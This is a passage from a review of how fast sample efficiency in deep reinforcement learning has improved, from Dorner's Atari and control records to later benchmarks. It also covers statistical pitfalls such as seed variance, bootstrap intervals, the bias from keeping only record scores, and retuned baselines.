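Dorner found that no agent set a new sample-efficiency record on the full set of 57 games in 2019 or 2020, partly because researchers were working on other goals. Agent57, from 2020, scored above the human reference on every game. The median barely reflects progress on the hardest games, because an agent can raise its scores on them without changing the middle score.

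The choice of thresholds also affects which advances the record captures. Schmitt and colleagues claimed that LASER had the best data efficiency of any agent trained for up to 200 million frames, because it had the highest score at 200 million. But its advantage is at scores above C51's, which is Dorner's highest threshold, so these thresholds don't capture it.

The lack of records in 2019 applies only to moderate scores. An agent from 2018 reached a median of 287.6% after 200 million frames. LASER reached 233% after 50 million frames and 431% after 200 million. Its training curve is almost straight, so it would have passed 287.6% at around 90 million frames, more than doubling the record efficiency at that threshold. The 90 million figure is rough because the 233% comes from the best of several settings and the 431% from a single setting.

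### Where the gains came from

Dorner found that almost all the record-holding algorithms were off-policy. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* offers more direct evidence that replay helps, because it compares versions of one agent with different amounts of replay. The versions that learned from stored samples needed far fewer frames than the on-policy version, A3C.

Two improvements to off-policy learning helped in more than one domain. The first corrects a bias in Q-learning. The Bellman equation uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten actions are equally good, the agent will pick the one whose value it overestimates most and carry the error into its value estimates for earlier situations. A second Q-network reduces the bias because the two networks are unlikely to overestimate the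 same action.

The other improvement is better exploration. DQN explores by occasionally taking random actions. Later researchers instead added adjustable noise to the network's weights, or gave the agent an incentive to keep its policy varied. Off-policy algorithms have more freedom to explore in these ways.

Learned models of the environment helped mainly in continuous control. The successful methods limited the build-up of prediction errors. Some predicted only short sequences, starting from states the agent had visited. Others penalized predictions that strayed too far from the training data, or trained the model to stay accurate over many steps. On the full Atari set, model-based agents of this kind had not yet matched DQN, although SimPLe drew attention to learning from very few samples.

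When an agent learns from images, rewards alone give it little information about what the images show. Auxiliary objectives give it more to learn from the same samples. In some methods, the agent compresses and reconstructs each image, or predicts how the compressed version will change. In others, it learns to assign similar values or internal representations to slightly altered copies of an image. These methods account for much of the fast progress on the image-based control tasks, where many researchers were also explicitly trying to improve sample efficiency.

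A list of what record-holding algorithms have in common does not show how much each technique contributed, because the algorithms differ in many ways at once, including their settings and the amount of computation they use per sample.

### Why progress may look too fast

Failure to retune baselines is probably the largest source of exaggeration. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, raised Rainbow's update frequency from once every four steps to eight times per step. With 100,000 steps per game, this version beat SimPLe on half of the 26 games, and its median score was more than ten percentage points higher. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) also retuned Rainbow, and its version matched SimPLe's final median after 70,000 steps.

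Dorner puts the gain from such retuning at more than tenfold when samples are very scarce. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, or about three years of progress at the 11-month rate. These results are not part of the 57-game trend, but they show how much efficiency early researchers may have left unused because they cared mainly about final scores. As interest in sample efficiency grew, researchers had more reason to tune for it, and the resulting gains appear as algorithmic progress in a fitted trend.

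In the control data, the first method to reach 6,000 points on HalfCheetah was a retuned version of DDPG, an algorithm from 2015. Dorner dated this result by the later paper that reported the tuning.

Dorner replies that if the effect were large, the early results should need many more samples than the trend lines predict, and they do not. This is only weakly reassuring, because a steadily growing emphasis on sample efficiency would make the whole line steeper without leaving the early results above it.

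The series starts with DQN, and that starting point may also be too weak. Training curves on Atari rarely reached the final scores reported for the same algorithms, and the shortfall was second-largest for DQN. If DQN's curve understates its performance, later algorithms' improvement over it looks larger than it was.

Hernandez and Brown found a similar sensitivity in image recognition. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain in efficiency since 2012 would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. If DQN's 200 million frames were too high by the same proportion, the 6.6-month doubling time calculated above would become 7.4 months.

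The choice of tasks biases the results in the same direction. Dorner chose popular benchmarks because they have many comparable results, but researchers are more likely to keep working on a benchmark when they are making progress on it. Progress may have been slower on less popular problems, such as games in which rewards are very hard to find.

### Why it may look too slow

The series leaves out some strong results, such as the version of MuZero limited to 200 million frames. If it would have set a record, the estimated doubling time is too long. (Dorner's paper speaks of underestimating the doubling time, which reverses the direction.)

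A fixed threshold does not capture progress in solving new tasks, which Dorner accepts may be the larger part of progress. But Dorner argues that more efficient training on tasks already solved in simulation, such as driving or controlling traffic lights, would have considerable economic value by itself.

Better simulators, or better transfer from them to real machines, would make robot training affordable sooner than the sample-efficiency trend suggests. Progress on real robots is hard to measure from published results. When Dorner checked, 31 papers had cited a 2018 set of robot benchmarks, but only one of them reported a result on it.

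### Errors that could go either way

Papers often did not explain exactly how they tested their agents, and random fluctuations can push a training curve over the threshold too soon. The record is especially sensitive to such errors because it keeps only the lowest count. A count that is too low makes later progress look slow if it comes early in the record, since nobody can beat it for years, and makes progress look fast if it comes late. Dorner suspects that the record for reaching C51's score contains an early outlier of this kind.

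The literature search may also have been more thorough for recent papers, because two of its three Google Scholar searches covered only 2019 and 2020. Recent papers that set no record were therefore more likely to enter the data than older ones. In the fit to every publication, these papers add points to the flat end of the Atari series, which probably lengthens the doubling time.

Published sample counts cover only the final training run, so they understate the experience used in development. OpenAI Five's final design, for example, took less than a third as long to train as the original agent. The omission distorts the trend only if the share of samples spent on development changes over time. Progress looks too fast if newer algorithms need more tuning, and too slow if they work with standard settings.

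The frame count reported for a result can leave out much of the experience used to produce it. For LASER, Schmitt and colleagues trained nine agents with different settings and plotted the best one at each point. In one version, the agents also learned from each other's experience. That version reached a median of 370% after 50 million frames per agent, drawing on a shared pool of up to 450 million frames per game.

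In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as logs of a human operator, and collects no samples itself. Better exploration cannot help such an agent, so Dorner expects slower progress there. If most real applications work this way, the published doubling times are too optimistic for them. A comparable record for offline learning would be hard to build because the field has no single established way to evaluate these methods, as Sujit et al. point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*. They propose plotting performance against training set size, which would produce the kind of curve a record needs.

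## Bringing the record up to date

Dorner's data end in August 2020. Extending them to December 2026 is difficult because many researchers now report scores after a small fixed number of steps instead of long training curves. Readers can use these scores to rank agents, but not to work out how many samples a new agent needs to match an old one. The published numbers are sufficient to calculate a new doubling time in only a few cases.

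### Atari after two hours of play

Atari 100k has the longest series of comparable results since 2019. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compiles most of the medians in the table below. The figures for DART and for the agent of August 2026 come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes agents from *PlayVirtual* (2021), *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduced EMERALD, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026). All scores are human-normalized, and a dash marks a missing median.

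| Published | Agent | Median over 26 games | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | SimPLe | 14% | Practice inside predicted screens |
| April 2020 | DrQ | 27% | Slightly altered copies of each image |
| July 2020 | SPR | 42% | Prediction of the agent's own compressed future states |
| June 2021 | PlayVirtual | 47% | SPR with added imaginary sequences |
| Late 2021 | EfficientZero | 109% | Search inside a learned model |
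| January 2023 | DreamerV3 | 49% | Practice inside a learned model |
| May 2023 | BBF | 92% | Larger network and more updates |
| March 2024 | EfficientZero V2 | 129% | Better search and better use of old samples |
| June 2024 | DART | 79% | Learned model built on a transformer |
| July 2025 | EMERALD | – (mean 134%) | Learned model built on a transformer |
| August 2026 | Chen and colleagues' agent | 105% | Several Q-networks with controlled updates |
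| November 2026 | MeanQ-BBF | – (interquartile mean 96%) | Five copies of BBF that share their estimates |

The largest jump came with EfficientZero. This agent compresses the screen into an internal state and learns to predict how that state and the reward change after each action. Before every move, it searches through possible sequences of actions using these predictions. The search results then become training targets for its policy and value estimates.

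EfficientZero V2 makes better use of old samples. The rewards recorded after an early sample reflect the choices of a much weaker policy, so they are a poor guide to what the agent could achieve now. The new version instead runs a new search from the same situation with its current networks and uses the average value from that search. It keeps the recorded rewards for recent samples, and for all samples early in training, when its predictions are inaccurate.

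EfficientZero V2 has held the record median since March 2024, at least among the agents in the table. Chen and colleagues report the highest median in their comparison, but that comparison leaves out both versions of EfficientZero, which score higher. EMERALD's mean of 134% is also well below the 243% that Wang and colleagues report for EfficientZero V2.

The ranking of agents here also depends on the summary statistic. BBF has a higher mean than the first EfficientZero (225% against 195%) but a lower median. Recent papers often prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and so leaves out the extreme games. On this measure, Chen and colleagues' agent scores 107% and BBF 104.5%. Wang and colleagues give no interquartile mean, but averaging the middle 14 of their 26 game scores yields about 130% for EfficientZero V2 and 114% for BBF, so EfficientZero V2 is probably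 ahead on this measure as well.

The same game scores reproduce the published medians of BBF and EfficientZero exactly. For EfficientZero V2, they give a median of 123% instead of the published 129%, and a mean of 268% instead of 243%. Its median is still the highest in the table.

MeanQ-BBF illustrates how much more computation recent gains have required. It averages the value estimates of five networks, which reduces noise in the training targets. When Feigenbaum and colleagues ran both methods at two updates per sample, MeanQ-BBF reached an interquartile mean of 96%, compared with 84% for BBF, but used about eight times the computation. BBF's published result at eight updates per sample is 104.5%, so quadrupling its updates appears to have raised the score more than the ensemble did, with less computation.

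None of these scores measures how many samples an algorithm needs, but one comparison roughly links them to Dorner's series. EfficientZero's designers described its result as close to DQN's after 200 million frames, which is 500 times the Atari 100k budget. A 500-fold gain is about nine doublings, or one every nine months over the 81 months from February 2015. Dorner's estimate of the doubling time at DQN's score was 11 months. However, Dorner's threshold was a median over all 57 games, while EfficientZero's result covers only the 26 that Kaiser and colleagues selected for fast early learning.

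At the full budget of 200 million frames, the record median has risen more slowly. A version of MuZero held the record in November 2019, at 731%. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,077% for Muesli, an agent from 2021. The record therefore rose 47% in about a year and a half, a rate of one doubling every 30 months, compared with every 23 months in Dorner's data.

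### Human-level play on all 57 games

The rate is much faster when measured at a much harder threshold. In March 2020, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human reference on all 57 Atari games. Agent57 learns 32 policies. Some pursue only the game score, while others also receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a controller learns which policy to play next. The agent needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to pass the human reference on its slowest game.

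In September 2022, Kapturowski and colleagues presented MEME, a reworked Agent57 that passed the same threshold with 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. MEME trains all its policies on every sample, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it. MEME also computes its training targets with the current network instead of an older copy, so the effect of a rare reward spreads faster through its value estimates. To keep training stable, it ignores samples that would push an estimate too far from the older copy's.

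The ratio of 78 billion to 390 million is 200, or 7.6 doublings. Over 30 months, that is a doubling time of 3.9 months, nearly three times as fast as Dorner's 11 months at DQN's score. The results for individual games may explain the difference.

| Comparison of MEME with Agent57 | Reduction in frames | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner, the smallest gain | 9-fold | 9.5 months |
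| Median game | 35-fold | 5.8 months |
| Average over games | 63-fold | 5.0 months |
| All 57 games | 200-fold | 3.9 months |
| Skiing, the largest gain | 721-fold | 3.2 months |

The number of frames an agent needs to reach the threshold on all 57 games depends only on its slowest game. MEME needed at most 390 million frames on the game that took Agent57 78 billion, a gain of at least 200-fold, compared with a median of 35-fold. This measure therefore reflects the game on which the earlier agent did unusually badly, where a later agent can most easily improve.

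Agent57's designers wanted to pass the human reference in every game and could use as many frames as that took, while Kapturowski and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of frames. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Skiing, Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. They also used a deeper network and replayed each sample more often. Part of the 200-fold gain therefore comes from tuning and extra computation per sample.

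A small change in the threshold would also have changed the result considerably. MEME was above the human reference on 54 games after 200 million frames, and passing it on the last three games nearly doubled the number of frames needed.

A line through two points provides no way to estimate its error and leaves out everything after the second point. If no agent has passed all 57 games with fewer frames since September 2022, the same 7.6 doublings now span 80 months, an average of 10.5 months each. Extrapolating the four-month rate assumes that a second improvement of the same size followed after the same interval.

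### Simulated bodies

The best recent data for continuous control come from a table in *WIMLE* (2026) that compares eight methods on the dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, whose bodies are among the hardest in the suite to control. The table lists scores after 100,000, 200,000, 500,000 and one million steps, so one can estimate how many steps each method needed to reach a given score. Each score is an interquartile mean over the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

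A convenient threshold is 0.527, the score that TD-MPC2 reached after a million steps. Straight-line interpolation between the published scores gives the last column.

| Published | Method | Score after 200,000 steps | Score after 1 million steps | Steps to reach 0.527 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | SAC | 0.008 | 0.069 | Not reached |
| January 2023 | DreamerV3 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Not reached |
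| October 2023 | TD-MPC2 | 0.058 | 0.527 | 1,000,000 |
| May 2024 | BRO | 0.290 | 0.864 | 670,000 |
| October 2024 | SimBa | 0.173 | 0.773 | 495,000 |
| January 2025 | MR.Q | 0.127 | 0.796 | 480,000 |
| February 2025 | SimbaV2 | 0.200 | 0.808 | 445,000 |
| February 2026 | WIMLE | 0.389 | 0.897 | 300,000 |

TD-MPC2 and WIMLE use a learned model of the environment, while BRO, SimBa and SimbaV2 rely mainly on larger networks designed to train stably. Each of the last six methods set a new record at this threshold, and a line through the six records gives a doubling time of 16 months. That is longer than Dorner's average of 11 months for control from simulator state, and much longer than the five to seven months Dorner found for an older humanoid task.

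The estimate of 16 months uses more records than many of Dorner's estimates, and all the scores come from one comparison. But interpolation over such wide gaps is imprecise, and BRO's scores rise oddly, from 0.290 at 200,000 steps to only 0.355 at 500,000 and then to 0.864. The rate also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, BRO needed about 890,000 steps and WIMLE about 460,000, which gives a doubling time of 22 months.

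*WIMLE* has a similar table for MyoSuite, a set of tasks with simulated muscles. SAC, from 2018, scores 0.714 there after a million steps, and SimbaV2 scores 0.724 after 100,000. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency in seven years corresponds to a doubling time of 26 months.

For control from images, the published averages give only an upper limit on the doubling time. On 20 tasks of the Control Suite, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 726 out of 1,000, with 100,000 steps on the easier tasks and 200,000 on the harder ones. DrQ-v2, a method from July 2021, averaged 705 on the same tasks after a million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper. If both papers count steps the same way, EfficientZero V2 did slightly better with a tenth of the data on half of the tasks and a fifth on the rest. This implies a doubling time of at most about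 11 months, which is consistent with Dorner's average of five.

### The Walker Walk prediction

In Walker Walk, a simulated two-legged body learns to walk, and the maximum score is 1,000. Dorner found that the number of samples needed to reach 400 points when learning from images halved every 4.5 months, and noted that if the trend continued, a single sample would be enough within six and a half years. Counting from August 2020, when the data end, that would be February 2027.

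The trend did not hold. Papers on this task usually report the score after 100,000 steps. The table combines figures from *PlayVirtual*, Wang and colleagues, and *ResWM* (2026).

| Year | Method | Walker Walk from images, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PlaNet | 224 |
| 2019 | Dreamer | 277 |
| 2020 | CURL | 403 |
| 2020 | DrQ | 612 |
| 2021 | SVEA | 747 |
| 2022 | MLR | 643 |
| 2023 | DreamerV3 | 771 |
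| 2024 | EfficientZero V2 | 889 |
| 2025 | ResAct | 772 |
| 2026 | ResWM | 694 |

CURL reached 400 points on Walker Walk after about 100,000 steps in April 2020. If the number of steps needed had then halved every 4.5 months, an agent would have needed about 70 by March 2024, when EfficientZero V2 appeared. An episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps, so the agent would have had to learn to walk from less than a tenth of one episode. Dreamer, in 2019, took 5,000 random steps before it started to learn.

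The table does not show when current agents pass 400 points, because most are well above that at 100,000 steps. A higher threshold gives a firmer estimate. In 2020, CURL scored 902 after 500,000 steps, and 47 months later EfficientZero V2 scored 889 after 100,000. Sample efficiency therefore improved at most about fivefold, a doubling time of at least 20 months. Dorner estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months at 800 points.

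Even this comparison may mix units. *Masked Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an agent on Walker Walk usually holds each action for two simulator steps. The CURL figures count simulator steps, but Wang and colleagues describe their budgets as interactions. If they mean the agent's decisions, EfficientZero V2 used 200,000 simulator steps, so the gain would be at most 2.5-fold and the doubling time at least 36 months.

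The early rate likely could not last because image-based agents had a limited gap to close with agents that receive the simulator's state and don't have to extract it from pixels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats SAC's results from simulator state as an approximate upper limit for agents that learn from images. SAC scores 891 after 100,000 steps in this setting. Image-based agents were far below that in 2020 and could improve quickly by getting better at extracting information from images. EfficientZero V2 has since closed most of the gap, matching SAC's score almost exactly.

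Further gains have to come from learning to walk in fewer steps, and progress has been slower for agents that learn from simulator state. After 50,000 steps, TD-MPC2 scores 966 and SAC scores 813. These agents are close to the maximum score, but they still need thousands of samples.

Learning from previously collected data can further reduce the number of steps an agent needs. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025), an agent that had also learned from earlier recordings scored 961 on Walker Walk from images after 150,000 steps, against 809 for DreamerV3. The 150,000 steps do not include those recordings. A record that mixes such agents with those that start from nothing would overstate progress in learning from scratch.

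### Exploration, unseen levels and real robots

In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must take a long series of correct actions before it receives any reward, so it learns almost nothing from random play. Agent57 and MEME provide two comparable dated results for reaching the human reference. Both agents passed it later on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye than on most other games. Go-Explore (2021) also beat the human reference, but it relied on an Atari-specific way of simplifying the screen. Atari 100k cannot add to these dated results. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that its small data budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy, and they doubt that an agent could learn some of the harder games from scratch with so little data.

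Three famous results in Minecraft cannot be compared with one another, because the number of samples means something different in each. In 2022, OpenAI's VPT learned to make a diamond pickaxe after training on a large collection of videos of human players. In 2023, DreamerV3 collected diamonds without any human data. Its successor, Dreamer 4, also collected them in 2025, after learning only from recordings and without playing the game during training.

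NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt, has a similar gap. The best-known contest, held in 2021, ranked finished programs by how well they played, and hand-written programs beat learned ones. The ranking includes dated scores but not the number of samples needed to reach a fixed level of play.

Procgen tests whether skills carry over to new situations. It generates its game levels by computer, and in a common version of the test, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels it has never seen. Chen and colleagues compare their 2026 agent with the PPO agent from the original Procgen paper. On unseen levels, the interquartile mean rose from 0.27 to 0.39, on a scale where the best possible play scores about 1, while the median rose only from 0.38 to 0.40. These results are comparable and six years apart, but two scores at the same training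 budget do not give a doubling time, and the comparison leaves out the methods that other researchers developed in between. A proper series should also track how many levels an agent needs, because an agent that trains for a million steps on one level learns little about the next.

The time an agent needs to learn on a real robot has become a selling point, but no two of the results here are clearly comparable. The papers cited in *STRIDE* (2026) and *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) include *A Walk in the Park* (2022), with a subtitle about learning to walk in 20 minutes, and a 2024 paper about learning to walk from "three minutes of real-world data". The 2024 method starts with a partly specified model of the robot's physics, while the 2022 method is model-free. The papers may also differ in the robot, the ground and what counts as walking. The drop from 20 minutes to three is therefore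 not good evidence that efficiency doubled about every nine months.

Some of the durations do not measure experience. The minutes in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* are computing time, during which many simulated robots practise at once. Shared benchmarks would solve these problems, but researchers hardly used the 2018 set, and the two other robot benchmarks that Dorner found had fewer than ten citations each.

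### Why the record is hard to keep

Dorner complained in 2021 that no comprehensive repository of reinforcement learning results existed. The nearest substitute was Papers with Code, a website where volunteers collected benchmark scores and linked them to papers, but it reportedly closed in 2025. Anyone who wants a long series of scores now has to assemble it from the comparison tables in individual papers, and those tables contain conflicting scores.

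| Result | One source | Another source |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, mean on Atari 100k | 44% (Wang and colleagues) | 33% (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*) |
| SPR, median on Atari 100k | 41.5% (as first published) | 37.1% (rerun for *PlayVirtual*) |
| DrQ-v2, Walker Walk from images | 682 after 100,000 steps (Wang and colleagues) | 280 after 150,000 steps (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*) |

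DrQ-v2 even appears to get worse with more data. Different random seeds, settings or ways of counting steps could contribute to such gaps. Results also change when researchers revise their papers or rerun their agents. Wang and colleagues give DreamerV3 a score of 31 on the Atari game Breakout, while *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper about another agent, gives it 10. On Battle Zone, the scores are 12,250 and 20,300.

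The environments change too. The simulated bodies in OpenAI Gym exist in several versions that can behave differently, and Dorner found that many papers did not say which they had used. Dorner's series for the gym tasks switches in 2019 from version 1 to a mixture of version 2 and unspecified versions, so a jump at that point could come from the software. The full standard set of 57 Atari games is not always available either. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses 56 because its version of the environment lacks the game Surround.

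Researchers also stop using a task once most methods do well on it. *V-Simba* (2026), which studies control from images, leaves out the easy tasks of the Control Suite "due to their low difficulty". This makes sense for testing a new agent, but it ends the series of results for those tasks.

Atari papers now use a wider range of training budgets and game sets. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after 10 million frames, which is 25 times the Atari 100k budget and a twentieth of the usual 200 million. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses the full 200 million frames, but on ten games chosen for their difficulty. *AtariBench* (2026) uses 20 games, played for 30 seconds at a time, to test models that process both images and language. These choices suit each paper's purpose, but none of the scores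 can extend the median over 57 games that Dorner tracked.

*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) offers a partial remedy, a public collection of more than 25,000 training runs to which anyone can contribute. Each run comes with its full log, settings, software versions and the command that started it. A researcher can look up when a run crossed any threshold instead of measuring a printed curve, and can repeat the run if the environment changes. The collection could also solve the problem of choosing thresholds after the fact, because a full log contains every score.

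Most of the runs, however, use standard implementations of established algorithms such as PPO, DQN and SAC. These runs provide fixed starting points for a trend, but the record also needs logs from the agents that achieved new best scores. Dorner suggested an easier step that any research group could take, which is to report how many samples a new algorithm needs to reach the scores that earlier papers used as thresholds.

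## Checking that a gain is real and comes from the algorithm

A new algorithm may appear to need fewer samples than an old one because it is better, or because its designers had lucky runs, tuned it more carefully, or gave it more computation per sample. A published training curve looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to repeat runs, retune the older algorithm and test the parts of the new one separately.

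### Seeds, code and settings

Two runs of the same program rarely give the same result. The network starts from random weights, the agent explores at random, and each update draws random samples from memory. All of this randomness comes from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016), although both came from the same algorithm. Because this is a single split, it shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference, but not how often they do.

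The choice of implementation also mattered. With the same network and settings, three public implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah after two million samples. Three implementations of DDPG averaged 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. Dorner's survey uses 2,000 points on this task as one of its thresholds, so whether DDPG reaches it within two million samples may depend on which implementation a researcher uses.

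Hyperparameter settings had the largest effects. When PPO's network changed from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units, its score fell from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah and from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a larger network requires changes to other settings, so a researcher who varies only one setting may conclude that a good design is useless.

They also calculated how uncertain a typical comparison is. On a simulated walker, an on-policy method called ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG over five runs each, with a 95% confidence interval of −81% to +112%.

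### A hundred runs per game

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined the same problem on Atari 100k. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs per game, and only a few from 10 or 20. The team ran five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a research group with only a few runs might have reported.

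The medians varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. DER, from *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, and OTR, from Kielak, were both retuned versions of Rainbow. OTR had the higher published median, but DER appears to be better based on the 100 runs.

DER also proved better than CURL, despite CURL's higher published score. That score was the best of ten evaluations during training, a method that rewards lucky evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result. Another method, SUNRISE, was reported using the best of eight settings for each game, which could account for much of its lead over DER.

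The median is a poor summary when there are few runs. It depends only on the one or two middle-ranked games, so an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing it. It is also biased. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the median of all 100 runs by 0.03, on a scale where human play is 1. This difference is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over DrQ.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores, or 130 of 260 for 26 games with ten runs each. For SPR, increasing the number of runs from three to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 but the expected interquartile mean by only 0.006.

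They also recommend a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the summary score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 50,000 repetitions).
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

These intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. With five runs, the interval for DrQ's lead over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, but the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18, so SPR may not have been better than DrQ.

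Bootstrap intervals are less reliable for single tasks, because there are only a handful of scores to resample. For many individual games, the intervals were still too narrow with 30 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as a default, but suggests checking whether the scores suit an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which needs fewer runs.

More than half the curves in Dorner's Atari series on sample efficiency come from *Rainbow*, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that its scores are from a single run per game. Taking the median over 57 games averages out some of the luck, but one run per game gives no direct measure of how much remains. In control from images, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their designers claimed to have beaten. Some of the individual gains in Dorner's image-based series may therefore be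 noise, even if the overall improvement is too large for noise to explain.

### Practice since 2021

Some recent papers follow this advice, though they may not be typical. For example, *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals and tests whether the differences between variants are significant.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tested how many seeds are enough by training agents with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. With three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, and it was unclear which method was best. The average relative width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to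 give similar results and the next 17 varied more. The benchmark uses ten seeds, which still left intervals of about 30% on the hardest tasks.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain. To compare two algorithms with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each needs about

n ≈ 15.7 · (σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, works this out for a σ of five percentage points. A gain of five points takes 16 seeds per method, three points take 44 and two points take 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

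Fixing the seed can make a run exactly repeatable, which is useful for finding bugs, but it gives no information about how the algorithm would do with another seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs with the same seed produced identical networks, while the final scores of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7%.

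### How luck improves a record

Because a record keeps only the best result, luck alone can improve it. Suppose ten algorithms are equally good and a researcher measures each of them once. The natural logarithm of the number of samples needed has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a typical measurement is off by about 20%. The lowest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. The record holder therefore appears to be more efficient than it is by a factor of

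e^(1.54 × 0.2) ≈ 1.36

even though there has been no progress at all. At a doubling time of 11 months, this would look like five months of progress. The apparent gain keeps growing as more algorithms enter the comparison, but ever more slowly.

| Equally good algorithms | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.12-fold |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.26-fold |
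| 10 | 1.54 | 1.36-fold |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.45-fold |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.65-fold |

If the algorithms really are improving, the bias is smaller, because older ones have little chance of winning by luck. The bias hardly matters for a long series with large gains. The Atari record at DQN's score improved by at least 4.84 doublings up to November 2019. Subtracting the full bias for ten algorithms, 0.44 doublings, would lengthen the doubling time from 11.8 months to 13. The record at C51's score improved by only 2.2 doublings, so the same bias would account for a fifth of the gain.

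The assumed standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic only where the training curve is steep. If an agent gains ten percentage points each time its samples double, seed noise of three points shifts the point where it crosses the threshold by 0.3 doublings, or about 0.2 in natural logarithms. If the curve has flattened to three points per doubling, the same noise shifts the crossing by one doubling, and the best of ten equal algorithms appears almost three times as efficient as it is. Efficiency estimates are therefore least reliable when the threshold is close to an algorithm's final score.

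Averaging five runs of each algorithm would cut the 1.36-fold bias to 1.15-fold. A remedy that needs less compute is to rerun only the record holder with new seeds and use the new result instead, because luck in the first runs does not affect the new ones. Researchers who compare many algorithms should also widen their confidence intervals. For ten comparisons, the commonly used Bonferroni correction replaces 95% intervals with 99.5% intervals.

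Large gains are much easier to confirm than small ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula for n gives two runs per algorithm for a doubling of sample efficiency, 19 for a gain of 20%, and 69 for a gain of 10%. (Two runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation, so in practice even a doubling needs more.)

### Old algorithms with new settings

More runs cannot correct an unfair comparison. The clearest example is the evaluation of SimPLe, the model-based agent introduced with the Atari 100k benchmark. Kaiser and colleagues compared it with a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data but did not publish that version's settings.

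Kielak argued that SimPLe's advantage over Rainbow came from making more updates. By training in a learned model of the game, SimPLe trains on at least 126 times as many steps as it collects, whereas Rainbow made only one update for every four real steps. The model's predictions cannot contain more information about the game than the recordings it learned from.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, by Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, makes a related theoretical argument. If a model perfectly reproduces the recorded experience, and an agent uses it only to predict one step ahead from situations in the recording, the agent's updates are the same as those from replaying the recording. A model with errors should not do better. The researchers expect models to help in other ways, such as looking ahead from the current situation to choose an action, which is part of what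 EfficientZero later did.

Both teams tested their arguments by changing Rainbow's settings while keeping the algorithm the same.

| | Original Rainbow | Van Hasselt and colleagues (DER) | Kielak (OTR) |
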